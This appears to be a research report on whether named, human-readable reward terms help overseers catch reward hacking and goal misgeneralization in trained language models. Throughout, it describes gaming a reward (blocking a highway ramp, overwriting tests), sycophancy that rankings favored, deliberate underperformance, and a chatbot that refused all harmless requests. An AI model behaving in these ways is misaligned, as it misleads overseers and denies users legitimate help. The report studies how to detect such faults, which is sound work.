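# Whether human-legible reward terms make misgeneralization easier to catch

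## Legible reward terms and the errors an overseer looks for

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes the basic loop, in which the system observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a number called the *reward*. Its rule for picking actions is called its *policy*, a word also used for the system itself. Training changes the policy so that it earns more reward. For a language model, the action is a response to a prompt.

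In a video game, the reward can come straight from the score. Answers to medical questions have no such score, so developers often train a second network, a *reward model*, to supply one. In the usual method, which Wu (2025) describes in the survey *Sailing by the Stars*, people mark the better response in each pair, and the reward model learns to score that response higher.

If a reward model gives one response 0.8 and another 0.3, nobody can tell from the scores whether the difference came from accuracy, tone or length. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined learned rewards with saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that affect the output. The rewards often relied on features of the environment that happened to accompany success.

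Designers build a legible reward from parts with human-readable names, such as "accurate" or "not sycophantic" (not flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the truth), and give each part its own score and weight. The hope is that an *overseer* can spot problems by reading these parts. The overseer is the person, team or auditing AI that must notice when training rewards or produces the wrong thing. How well this works depends on the kind of problem and where in the process it starts.

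### The reward and its named parts

In its simplest form a legible reward is a weighted sum:

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is the score on one term, and each w is that term's weight, which sets how much a point on that term counts relative to a point on another. The name describes the term's purpose to the overseer. The *scorer* turns a response or a state into the number s. Only the numbers reach the policy, so if the scorer is code, a designer could rename "accurate" to "purple" without changing training.

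Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used this formula with a *rubric*, a list of weighted written criteria that are each checked separately. They divided the sum by the total weight so that scores were comparable between prompts with long and short lists. "Essential" criteria had a weight of 1.0, "important" ones 0.7 and "optional" ones 0.3.

In an invented case with those weights, a parent writes that a feverish baby will not wake properly. The rubric gives 1.0 for telling the parent to call an ambulance, 0.7 for explaining the danger signs and 0.3 for mentioning fluids. A response consisting only of "call an ambulance now" earns 1.0 out of 2.0, or 0.5. A response that covers the danger signs and fluids but leaves out the ambulance also earns 0.5. An overseer who sees only the total would rate the two responses equally, but one who sees the separate terms can tell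 that the second leaves out the ambulance, an omission that could lead to the child's death.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving a language model the whole list of criteria and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. The criteria are still readable, but none has its own score, so the overseer sees only one number. This version got the best overall results in their medical and science tests. They found fixed weighted sums easier to interpret but harder to tune. So more legible rewards may perform worse, at least in this setup.

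Other designs are only partly legible. The reward model in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) scores responses on named dimensions such as honesty, verbosity and safety, but a small network sets the weights of those dimensions for each context. An overseer can read the scores but can't see the reasons for the weights.

One of the three kinds of scorer is *code*, which suits anything a program can check, such as whether a summary stays under 200 words. Training on math problems with an answer key uses the formula above with a single term.

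A *probe* is a small classifier that detects a concept from a model's activations, the numbers computed inside the network. Suppose a chatbot writes a short biography of a local politician and invents a university degree. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes to estimate from activations how likely such a claim is to be made up. They trained further probes to reward the model for retracting or correcting the claim.

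A *judge* is a language model that decides whether a response meets a criterion, such as whether a reply to a customer apologizes for a late parcel. The criterion's wording affects the score because the judge reads it.

### Five links where errors can enter

Several steps lie between a human wish and a trained system:

1. what people want;
2. the words they choose for it;
3. what the scorer measures under those words;
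4. how the weights combine the scores;
5. what the policy learns.

What people want can itself be the problem, because they may want conflicting things or have no settled view about a case they never imagined. Steven Byrnes's introduction, *Reward Function Design*, treats confused or self-contradictory intentions as edge cases and concentrates on clear-cut cases, such as an AI waiting for its chance to murder its programmers. That is reasonable for murder, but unclear cases are fairly common for a term like "helpful".

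A designer can also choose a reward term that sounds like the goal but measures something different. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated cars merging onto a highway, with a trained policy controlling some of them. The goal was short commutes, but the policy was rewarded for high average velocity. Small policies merged their cars, slowing traffic a little. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down. This raised average velocity but also lengthened the average commute, because the people on the ramp were stuck there.

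A designer can also omit a goal from the reward entirely. In the same researchers' simulated epidemic, one reward covered health and the economy but ignored political cost, and the larger policy imposed restrictions before the public could see any reason for them. Of the nine flawed rewards they built, five led to a drop in what the designers actually wanted. These failures occurred even though the reward terms had plain names, and "velocity" is about as legible as a term can be. Such names might still help someone notice the failures.

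A reward term can have a well-chosen name and still be measured poorly. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a city measures velocity only on highways because monitoring every road is too costly, and this pushes congestion onto local streets. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a language-model policy that learns to write long explanations because the reward model associates length with quality. A reward term named "quality" would then partly track word count.

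Weights look like the most transparent part of the formula, since anyone can read them off the page. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, showed that they can mislead. A criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by a gap:

real influence of term k = wₖ × Δₖ

where Δₖ is the judge's average score for responses that meet the criterion minus its average score for responses that do not. If a judge is decisive about "uses bullet points" and hesitant about "is medically sound", then at equal weights the bullet points count for more. With one small judge model the gap averaged about 22 points across criteria, with a standard deviation of about 9.

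Rescaling the scores until all the gaps match made the reward less accurate when Fan and colleagues tried it using the true labels. The share of response groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise in that criterion. An overseer who wants to know what a reward really favors therefore needs to know how the scorer behaves as well as what the weights are, and cannot fix the mismatch just by rescaling.

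Adding scores up causes a separate problem, seen in the case of the feverish baby, because easy points can make up for a missed essential. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a small language model was trained on a weighted sum of medical criteria. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of criteria used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physician-written criteria not used in training. Grouping the same training criteria so that they all had to be met together, without rewording them, recovered a third of the loss, so at least that third came from adding up the scores rather than from the wording.

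### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization

When a policy raises the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to stand for, or while harming it, that is *reward hacking*. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, gave the first formal definition. Write J for the reward that a policy can expect on average. A measured reward is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

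J_measured(π′) > J_measured(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

In the traffic example, π merges and π′ blocks the ramp. A single such pair is enough to make a reward hackable, so most practical rewards are hackable to some degree. Training may still never find π′, though Pan and colleagues found that it did so more often with more capable policies.

*Goal misgeneralization* is competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The reward can be perfectly correct. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that earned reward for visiting colored spheres in the right order. During training an expert bot always walked the right route, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then swapped in a bot that walked a wrong route. The agent followed that one too, steering neatly around the obstacles and collecting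 penalty after penalty. (CoinRun, a game in which agents learned to run to the end of the level when the reward was for reaching a coin, is the best-known case.)

When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. The agent failed to generalize, but this was not goal misgeneralization because it was not pursuing anything. Shah and colleagues use that term only if the system is competent enough to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, perhaps after a little tuning, and behaves consistently with some other goal instead.

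An overseer has to look for the fault in different places for reward hacking and misgeneralization. In reward hacking, the measured reward is high but the outcome is bad, so something is wrong with the words, the scorer or the weights. In the spheres example, the fault was in the policy. The reward was right, and it was low in the new situation, as it should have been. The training scores showed little sign of the fault because following the expert and finding the right order earned the same reward.

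Researchers use "misgeneralize" for reward models as well as policies, which can be confusing. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a reward model can misgeneralize even from correctly labeled data, because many different scoring rules fit the same labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a "reward-model generalization gap", in which the reward model predicts people's preferences well on its training data but worse on the responses of the policy it is training. Optimization pushes the policy toward kinds of response that were rare in that data, so the reward model has to extrapolate. For example, a "polite" term learned from customer emails might give full marks to a groveling refusal. If the policy then learns to grovel, that is reward hacking, but it began with the reward term misgeneralizing.

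Authors draw these lines in different places:

- The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates exploiting a flawed training reward from "task gaming", which is cheating on a task stated in the prompt, for instance by overwriting the tests that a program must pass. Task gaming can arise without any flaw in the training reward. Skalse and colleagues' definition does not cover it.
- *AI Finds A Way* (2026) counts glitches in the training environment as reward hacking alongside flaws in the reward itself, and concedes that the boundary between them is fuzzy.
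- Byrnes uses "reward hacking" and "outer misalignment" almost interchangeably, and equates goal misgeneralization with "inner misalignment". The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) instead links the two failures, since hacks learned on one task can carry over to others.
- An earlier definition of goal misgeneralization, by Di Langosco and colleagues, asks for goal-directed behavior and low reward, but not for the ability to do the intended task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this definition never formally fixes how low "low" is.

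This disagreement is partly about terminology, but it affects the evidence. Someone who reports that named reward terms exposed "reward hacking" may mean a faulty scorer, a bug in a simulator or a chatbot that cheated on an assigned task.

### What "easier to catch" has to mean

The claim that named terms make errors easier to catch is hard to test until someone specifies the comparison. A fair test would give two groups of overseers the same policies with the same known faults. One group would see the named scores, and the other would see a single number from an opaque reward of equal quality. Named terms pass the test if the overseers who see them find more of the faults, raise fewer false alarms, or reach the same findings earlier or with fewer resources, provided the gain outweighs any loss on the other measures.

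Evaluations should count false alarms separately from caught errors. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, had contractors plant subtle bugs in code, then measured whether a review caught the planted bug and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks. Longer reviews tended to catch more and to invent more. A long list of reward terms carries a similar risk. If each of twenty terms has an independent 5% chance of looking suspicious when nothing is wrong, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Review time matters too, since the contractors in that study spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review.

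Timing matters because the damage can be sudden. In four of Pan and colleagues' nine cases, the policy's behavior changed sharply once the model passed a certain size, with little warning. They therefore proposed a detection task in which the detector must flag a policy whose true reward has begun to drop while rarely flagging a harmless one.

The comparison also has to measure what overseers conclude, not just what information they have. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted hidden behaviors in 56 language models and compared the same auditing agent with and without various tools. Some tools that produced accurate evidence when tested alone did not help the agent find the behavior. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether three tools for reading a model's activations helped an AI predict how changes to a prompt would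 change the model's behavior. None of them beat simply reading the transcript. Named reward scores could likewise be accurate without helping an overseer who can already read the responses.

The easiest condition to forget is that the two rewards must be of equal quality, for instance in how accurately they predict people's preferences. Gunjal and colleagues' best rubric method beat a direct overall rating by up to 31% on a medical benchmark. A better reward may well produce a policy with fewer faults, so a count of faults caught would mix the benefit of better training with the benefit of readable terms. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured preference accuracy for a reward model split into human-readable concepts. Its method of choosing which concept labels to collect sped up the learning of the concepts without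 lowering that accuracy, but this result does not compare named terms with an opaque reward. A test of readable terms should also count reward hacking and goal misgeneralization separately, since an overseer reading named scores could catch a bad scorer every time and still miss an agent that has learned to follow the wrong bot.

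## The case that named terms expose errors

The case for legible rewards starts from the fact that ordinary preference labels don't record the reason for a choice, so a reward model trained on them learns from good and bad reasons alike. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, argue that developers then can't easily tell which considerations the reward favors, and usually have to collect new judgments to change what it favors. Written principles don't solve this problem either, because an instruction to be helpful and avoid harm doesn't specify how much help is worth how much harm.

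A designer can read and question each named term, change its weight, fix its sign or delete it before training starts. Proponents also argue that an unwanted preference is less likely to go unnoticed in a reward built from a restricted list of terms, because the learned reward can include only what those terms can express.

### Reading a breakdown

Suppose a man with a cold tells a chatbot that he plans to take some leftover antibiotics. Response A explains that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics won't help. Response B calls it a sensible plan, then mentions that antibiotics work only on bacteria. An invented reward scores both responses on three terms:

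| Term | Weight | Score of A | Points for A | Score of B | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Clarity | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Agreement with the user | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Total | | | 0.75 | | 0.83 |

An overseer who sees only the totals learns just that B scores slightly higher. The breakdown shows that B loses 0.12 on accuracy, ties on clarity and wins because it gains 0.20 for agreeing. Training on this reward would push the chatbot toward telling people what they want to hear. Whoever added the agreement term may have only wanted the chatbot to be friendly.

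If the designer changes the weight on agreement to −0.2, B's score falls to 0.43 while A's stays at 0.75. Deleting the term would also put A ahead, since B would then score 0.63. B wins only when the weight is above 0.12. The designer can work this out without collecting new labels.

The penalty on agreement also causes a problem. Suppose the man plans to rest and drink plenty of fluids. A response that rightly endorses this plan might score 0.9 for accuracy, 0.7 for clarity and 1 for agreement, for a total of 0.55. A response that invents an objection might score 0.6, 0.7 and 0, for a total of 0.57, so the reward favors arguing with a user who is right. The designer wanted to penalize flattery but penalized all agreement. The breakdown would reveal this mistake too, but only if someone tested a case where the user is right.

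Score breakdowns are also useful during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends logging every component score for each response. When a policy games the total score, the total rises, so the gaming looks like success. The guide contrasts a bare score of 0.42 with an audit showing that the model lost points by guessing about obscure people and things.

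The idea predates rewards for chatbots. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) learned rewards from people's comparisons of short videos and represented each reward as a tree. The tree consists of yes-or-no tests on quantities such as the distance to a goal, and each branch ends in a fixed reward. In one of their tasks, a simulated car sometimes drove to its goal and sometimes didn't move toward it. The tree contained a penalty for leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead of the starting point. Most of the successful drives in the data had gone straight ahead, so the algorithm had wrongly treated staying in the corridor as good in itself.

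Bewley and Lecue also compared the reward breakdowns of two episodes from late in training, both in the top 10% by learned reward. In one, the car earned its reward by reaching the goal, while in the other it drove straight ahead with the goal behind it. Anyone looking only at the totals would have taken both for successes. But they already knew the car was misbehaving when they examined the tree, so this is better evidence that readable terms help people explain a fault than that they help people notice one.

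In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first trained a chatbot reward model on data that included human safety ratings. The policy trained with it refused every harmless request in their test set. The ratings included many examples of good refusals of dangerous requests, but too few of bad refusals of harmless ones. The team discovered this only after a full training run.

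Their alternative broke the desired behavior into yes-or-no statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user's morals". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true of a response, and the team added a weighted sum of these estimates to the score from an ordinary reward model. On a measure that combines safety with not refusing harmless requests, a policy trained with the rules scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained on a repaired version of the human ratings and 95.8 for one trained with no safety data. People can notice that a chatbot refuses everything without named terms. The advantage Mu and colleagues describe is faster correction, because an improved rule applies to all the data at once, while relabeling takes much longer. They expected rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks, such as judging essay quality.

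### Turning a constitution into 329 terms

Gaebler and colleagues built a much larger list by having Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's published constitution into 329 rubric items. The constitution describes how the company's Claude AI models should behave. Each item has a definition, a scoring scale, a source passage and notes for the judge. About 60% of the items concern avoiding harm or being helpful.

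A higher score on each item was meant to always indicate more of one thing, so overly harsh and overly soft feedback became separate items. Behaviors that a judge can't assess from the available information were left out. One of these was deliberate underperformance. An overseer would very much want to know about it, but a judge who sees a single weak response can't tell whether the model could have done better.

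Most of the 329 items rarely distinguished between responses in the experiments, so the researchers used 89. They worked with three open models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored a set of candidate responses on the 89 items. It also ranked the same responses from best to worst according to the constitution, with the full text in its prompt. The researchers then fitted the weights that best explained the rankings, using a standard formula for the chance that a model picks response i as the best of a set:

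P(i is picked) = exp(Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ)

Here R is the weighted sum of a response's scores, and the denominator sums over every response not yet picked. After each pick, the formula is applied again to the remaining responses. For the advice on antibiotics, the original totals of 0.75 and 0.83 give B a 52% chance of being picked. Fitting starts from many rankings and finds the weights that make them most likely. The weights therefore describe what each model's rankings favored, which may differ from what the constitution asked for.

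The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, even though the constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. An opaque reward model trained on Gemma's rankings could have learned the same preference, but it would have had no weight labeled "sycophancy" for a reader to check.

An early version of the sycophancy item looked for signs such as words of praise, which would have penalized deserved praise. In the final version, the judge removes the user's opinion from the prompt and gets a fresh response from the same model. It then scores how far the original response had moved from the fresh response toward what the user wanted to hear. A companion item, "performative independence", measures movement in the opposite direction. The researchers penalized both, so a model gained nothing by disagreeing with users who were right.

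The researchers tested the penalty by having models rate the same piece of writing from 1 to 5 after the user said they liked it and after the user said they disliked it. A model that ignores the user's opinion would give the same rating both times. Penalizing sycophancy substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The training used poems and solutions to math problems, but the gap also narrowed on written arguments. With strong penalties, it was smaller than in any of the other models tested for comparison. Some of the gap remained, partly because of grading errors. Even a huge penalty can select the more sycophantic response if the judge mistakenly gives it the lower sycophancy score.

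The researchers also refitted the weights so that no desirable behavior could have a negative weight and no undesirable one a positive weight, and got similar results. The constraint protects against a bad weight that nobody notices. But it also removes a useful warning, because an overseer who sees only the constrained weights can't tell that Gemma's rankings favored sycophancy.

Reading weights is useful only if changing them does what their names suggest. In these experiments it mostly did:

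- **Political arguments.** The researchers raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones. All three models moved toward conservative positions, including on subjects that they had kept out of training, such as abortion and guns.
- **Helpfulness.** Raising the weights on four helpfulness items made responses more helpful. It also made them more harmful, because the test used requests where the more helpful answer tended to be the less safe one.
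- **Interactions.** The political weights had little effect on harmfulness. Raising the helpfulness weights did make some of the models trained to be conservative more liberal, especially Gemma.

The positive weight in Gemma's reward is probably the proponents' best example. It was a real error that went against written instructions, and it could be read before anyone trained a policy on it. Someone could also check an opaque reward model for sycophancy before training by giving it matched pairs of responses, but they would need a separate test for each behavior. A list of 89 weights covers many behaviors at once, including some the overseer might not have thought to test.

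Still, Gaebler and colleagues were already looking for sycophancy. Earlier research had found that rewards learned from preferences often favor it, and they had chosen it as one of their test cases. They didn't test how many people without that suspicion would spot the problem from the 89 weights (studies of human auditors come later in the report). They also didn't establish that their reward was as good as an opaque one. On the prompts about helpfulness and harm, the rewards fitted to Gemma and Qwen agreed with five existing reward models about as well as those models agreed with one another. Agreement was weaker for GPT-OSS, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.45, and on the other tasks. The researchers rightly add that close agreement wouldn't prove much, since the existing reward models may themselves favor sycophancy.

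The paper lists a limitation that is serious for anyone worried about reward hacking. The model was trained to imitate the highest-reward response from a fixed pool of candidates for each prompt. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own responses and can find ones that no designer would have put in the pool, including ways to game the judge. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the terms would keep their meaning when a policy can search for high-scoring responses.

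Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that grading errors affect both the fitted weights and the choice of training responses. The weights also give no direct control over a behavior that the rubric leaves out. Training might even push the policy toward such a behavior if it correlates with high scores on the rubric's items.

### Giving a bias fewer places to hide

The argument for restricting the list of terms comes from research on decisions about people. A program trained on a company's past hiring decisions would learn the managers' prejudices along with their good judgment. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) proposes giving such programs only candidates' scores on criteria defined by experts. Suppose the managers favored applicants who rowed at college. A program that reads whole résumés can learn the same preference, but one that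 sees only scores for experience and writing can't, unless rowers also tend to score differently on those. In the paper's tests, models trained this way showed smaller disparities between groups and selected better candidates.

Gaebler and colleagues tried the same idea on language models. They described a person and asked the model to recommend one of two occupations, one in which women held at least 90% of the positions and one in which they held at most 10%. The descriptions came in pairs that differed only in the person's name and pronouns. The researchers then corrupted the preference labels by flipping each label that went against the gender stereotype with probability q, which they raised in steps from 0 to 1. At q = 1, every label favored the stereotype.

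Policies trained with ordinary neural reward models picked up the bias, and their share of stereotyped recommendations rose substantially with q. Policies trained with the rubric rewards changed little. The same pattern appeared in movie recommendations, which were not part of the training. The results were similar whether or not the researchers fixed the signs of the weights.

One rubric item measures whether a model treats comparable people differently, but no item records who benefits. A weight on that item can therefore discourage or encourage unequal treatment, but it can't favor sending women to nursing and men to construction over the reverse. Gaebler and colleagues point out that this preference could still enter through other items that correlate with stereotyped recommendations.

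The comparison was not quite even. The researchers trained the neural reward models on 400 corrupted pairs, but fitted the rubric rewards to 200 corrupted pairs plus uncorrupted rankings from the three other tasks, which would have helped keep the weights stable. This may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it, because the neural models responded so strongly to the bias.

The restriction protects the policy from the bias, but it doesn't show an overseer that the labels were bad. Someone reading the rubric weights at q = 1 would find no entry for "follows gender stereotypes", because the rubric has none. Any bias that did get through would appear under another name. For example, if judges gave slightly higher marks for "care grounded in the user's situation" when a recommendation matched the stereotype, the fitted weight on that item would rise, and an overseer would have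 no obvious reason to worry about it.

### Finding terms that nobody wrote down

A rubric works best when its designers know in advance what could go wrong. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and offers a way to search the training data for terms the designers missed. The team, from the interpretability company Goodfire, worked mostly with the language model Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, a widely used public set of prompts with a chosen and a rejected response to each. Developers can train a model directly on such pairs without building a separate reward model, but then they have no reward terms to read until someone extracts them. An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), also starts from the data and turns preference labels into written principles that people can check for bias.

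The search relies on a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-describes a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to something recognizable, such as refusing a request or discussing scripture. The method has four main steps:

1. Run the autoencoder on every prompt and on both responses to it.
2. Group features that tend to appear together, since a single feature is often too narrow to describe a behavior.
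3. For each group, measure how much more it appears in chosen responses than in rejected ones, and compare this difference between one kind of prompt or topic and the rest of the data.
4. Have a language model describe the groups with the largest contrasts, and let a person browse the examples.

The comparison in the third step is a subtraction:

Δ = (average difference inside the cluster) − (average difference outside it)

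Suppose a group of features for praising the user is stronger in chosen responses by 0.30 on physics questions and by 0.05 elsewhere. The difference, Δ, is 0.25, which suggests that training on the data teaches the model to flatter people who ask about physics. Without the subtraction, many features would look important just because chosen responses tend to be longer. Looking at one kind of prompt at a time also helps with behaviors that are good on some prompts and bad on others. If refusals are more common in chosen responses overall, an overseer still doesn't know whether the data rewards refusing dangerous requests or harmless ones.

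Some of what the team found in Dolci was alarming. Many examples rewarded complying with unsafe requests, and Llama did become easier to talk into harmful answers after training on the pairs. Smaller clusters, often around 0.1% of the data, taught more peculiar habits:

- flattering users who asked speculative physics questions;
- writing fan fiction with questionable content;
- recognizing which benchmark a test question came from;
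- adding links to answers on sensitive subjects, almost all of them invented.

All four became more common after training. It is hard to imagine a designer sitting down to write a rubric item for physics flattery.

Bhalla and colleagues also predicted from the data how much each group of features would grow or shrink, then compared the model's responses before and after training. When they searched for response concepts across the whole dataset, the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). For behaviors tied to particular kinds of prompt, they explained 58%, probably because many of those clusters were so small. This is strong evidence that someone can tell, at least broadly, what a preference dataset will teach a model before training on it. However, the test used prompts from Dolci, so it shows less about how the model would behave on unfamiliar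 ones.

Nobody seems to have done the equivalent for reward hacking yet. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the insides of reward models, proposes a suitable experiment. A researcher would train a reward model to ignore one quality, check whether the library identifies the gap, and then train a policy to see whether that quality is the one that suffers. The library's developers call this the boldest test the library allows.

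Finding a bad lesson is only useful if the overseer can do something about it. Bhalla and colleagues tested several remedies by planting traits in the data. They rewrote 5% of the responses in an early stage of training to show a trait such as cheerfulness, overconfidence or a habit of bringing up goblins. For 5% of the preference prompts they also made new pairs in which the chosen response had the trait and the rejected one did not. That was enough to have the model mentioning goblins in half of its responses to a set of benchmark questions. One remedy was to subtract a score for the trait from the reward:

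new reward = old reward − λ × (trait score)

This works the same way as putting a negative weight on agreement, with λ setting the size of the penalty. It greatly reduced the planted traits, as did most of the other remedies. Deleting the offending words from the training data worked less well for traits like cheerfulness, which are spread across a whole response. The researchers already knew which traits they had planted and had built a detector for each, so they were testing the removal of a known problem. They didn't test whether their search would have found the goblins.

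The remedies had more mixed results on the problems already in Dolci. Subtracting a score worked fairly well for unsafe compliance, and generally made models of several sizes more likely to refuse harmful requests without refusing many more harmless ones. For the four peculiar habits, the best remedy reduced each on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant. The fan fiction persisted even after the team removed matching examples from the preference data. They then found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the data from an earlier stage of training, which they think helped the habit persist.

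Targeting one behavior could also change others. When the researchers tried to reduce a single kind of formatting, such as bold text, the model often used fewer tables, emoji and dashes as well. Some of the probes they had trained to detect one kind of formatting responded to formatted text in general. The autoencoder's features were more precise but had less effect on the formatting they targeted, possibly because the autoencoder had split "bold" into several narrower features and the researchers had penalized only some of them.

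## The case that names hide what is measured

Skeptics accept that an overseer can read a term's name and weight, but object that the name is only the designer's description of a score, which may track something else. In the example of the man with a cold, response B won because it gained 0.20 for "agreement with the user", and anyone who trusts that label will conclude that the reward favors flattery. If the scorer was counting exclamation marks, that conclusion is wrong, and giving the term a negative weight would only make the chatbot use fewer of them.

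The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this worry in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), where he criticized colleagues for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program still has to demonstrate, and is the person most likely to be fooled. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believes that it understands. Another of his examples, retold in Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You*, is a program that represents the idea that happiness is a state of mind by linking the symbol HAPPINESS to the symbol STATE-OF-MIND. Renaming the second symbol G1073 makes the program seem to contain much less knowledge about happiness. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) describes how the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell later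 used McDermott's phrase for one of several common fallacies about AI.

The same test works on a reward. If the three terms for the antibiotics question were named G1, G2 and G3, an overseer would learn that B won on G3. To find out whether that was a problem, they would have to look at which responses score high on G3, and they should do the same when the term has a reassuring name. The test fits language-model judges slightly less well, because a judge given only "G3" as a criterion would have nothing to check. But a judge can still apply "helpful" differently from how the person who wrote it meant it.

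Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, make a related argument about machines that watch people and infer what they want. Someone who doesn't know about bike lanes may stand in one while waiting to cross the road. An observer who assumes that she does know could conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her. The researchers give a limit on how much damage such a mistake can do:

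performance gap ≤ γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² × D

Here D is the largest difference between how the person thinks actions turn out and how they really do, R_max is the largest reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The multiplier on R_max × D is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. The result is an upper limit, so the actual damage can be far smaller.

They also simulated walkers in a maze, some of whom didn't know that they could walk through certain gaps. One such walker preferred the pink goal but could reach it in only one of three mazes, and settled for the yellow goal in the other two. A program that inferred only the walker's preferences wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that the walker preferred yellow. A program that also inferred what the walker knew got the preference right. People did too, and the answers of 100 participants were much closer to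 the second program's.

An overseer reading a reward term is in a similar position to the observer, because they have to work out what a score responds to before they can say what the reward favors. The human results are mildly encouraging because they show that people can reason about someone else's concepts. But the researchers explicitly asked participants whether the walker knew about the gaps, and a table of named scores doesn't prompt anyone to ask the equivalent question.

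### When two concepts agree on every labeled case

Designers usually check a scorer by comparing it with human labels. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot has a reward term called "warns about side effects", and pharmacists have labeled 500 of its replies. In this sample, every reply that gives a warning also tells the customer to talk to a doctor, and no other reply mentions doctors. A scorer that detects warnings gets 100% on the labeled replies, and so does one that looks for the word "doctor".

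In new replies, warning the user and mentioning a doctor don't always go together. "This can make you dizzy, so don't drive tonight" is a warning that doesn't mention a doctor. "No need to bother your doctor, these are perfectly safe" mentions a doctor and is about the worst thing the chatbot could write.

In symbols, let h(x) be the pharmacists' verdict on reply x, let s(x) be the scorer's, and let L be the set of labeled replies. Then it is possible that

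h(x) = s(x) for every x in L, but h(x′) ≠ s(x′) for some x′ outside L.

Accuracy on L depends only on the replies in L, so it can't reveal the difference.

More labels help if the labelled replies come from the same source as the replies the scorer will face. If a scorer disagrees with the pharmacists on 1% of such replies, the chance that 300 randomly chosen ones contain no disagreement is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 agreements in a row are decent evidence that disagreements are rare, but only for replies of that kind, and reinforcement learning tends to produce other kinds.

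Two scorers can also have the same accuracy and differ greatly in usefulness. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) trained models to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types, Glorps and Drents. The models first detected named features, such as the shape of the head or the presence of knees, and then used these to predict the type. The researchers had either a simulated expert or a language model correct the detected features. Each was right about 80% of the time, but the expert's corrections produced 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have, and the language model's produced only 11%. The language model was no better than chance at spotting knees, the feature that most often needed correcting.

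The researchers also tried forbidding a negative weight on knees. A designer might reasonably do this because both types of robot can have knees, and Gaebler and colleagues fixed the signs of their reward weights for a similar reason. But the correct weight on knees was negative. The constrained model still scored 91.5% in training, compared with 93.0% without the constraint, so it would probably have passed a routine accuracy check. However, correcting all of its features improved it by only one or two percentage points, compared with about eight for the unconstrained model.

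### Three forms of concept drift

Even a term that starts out measuring roughly the right thing can stop doing so. *Concept drift* is a change in what a named term picks out, and it has three main causes:

- people use the system in new situations;
- training shifts the policy's outputs toward the scorer's mistakes;
- someone or something changes the scorer.

Skirzyński and colleagues' robots had ten styles of foot, five pointy and five flat, and whether a robot's feet were pointy helped determine its type. The training pictures showed only six of the styles, so someone listing features from those pictures would have named those six. Once the researchers had corrected every feature, a model using this list was right 92% of the time on robots with familiar feet and 77% of the time on robots with unfamiliar feet. The answers it relied on for the unfamiliar feet were all true, since those robots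 had none of the six named styles, but they no longer showed whether the feet were pointy. A model that had "pointy or flat" as a single feature was right 91% of the time on the same robots.

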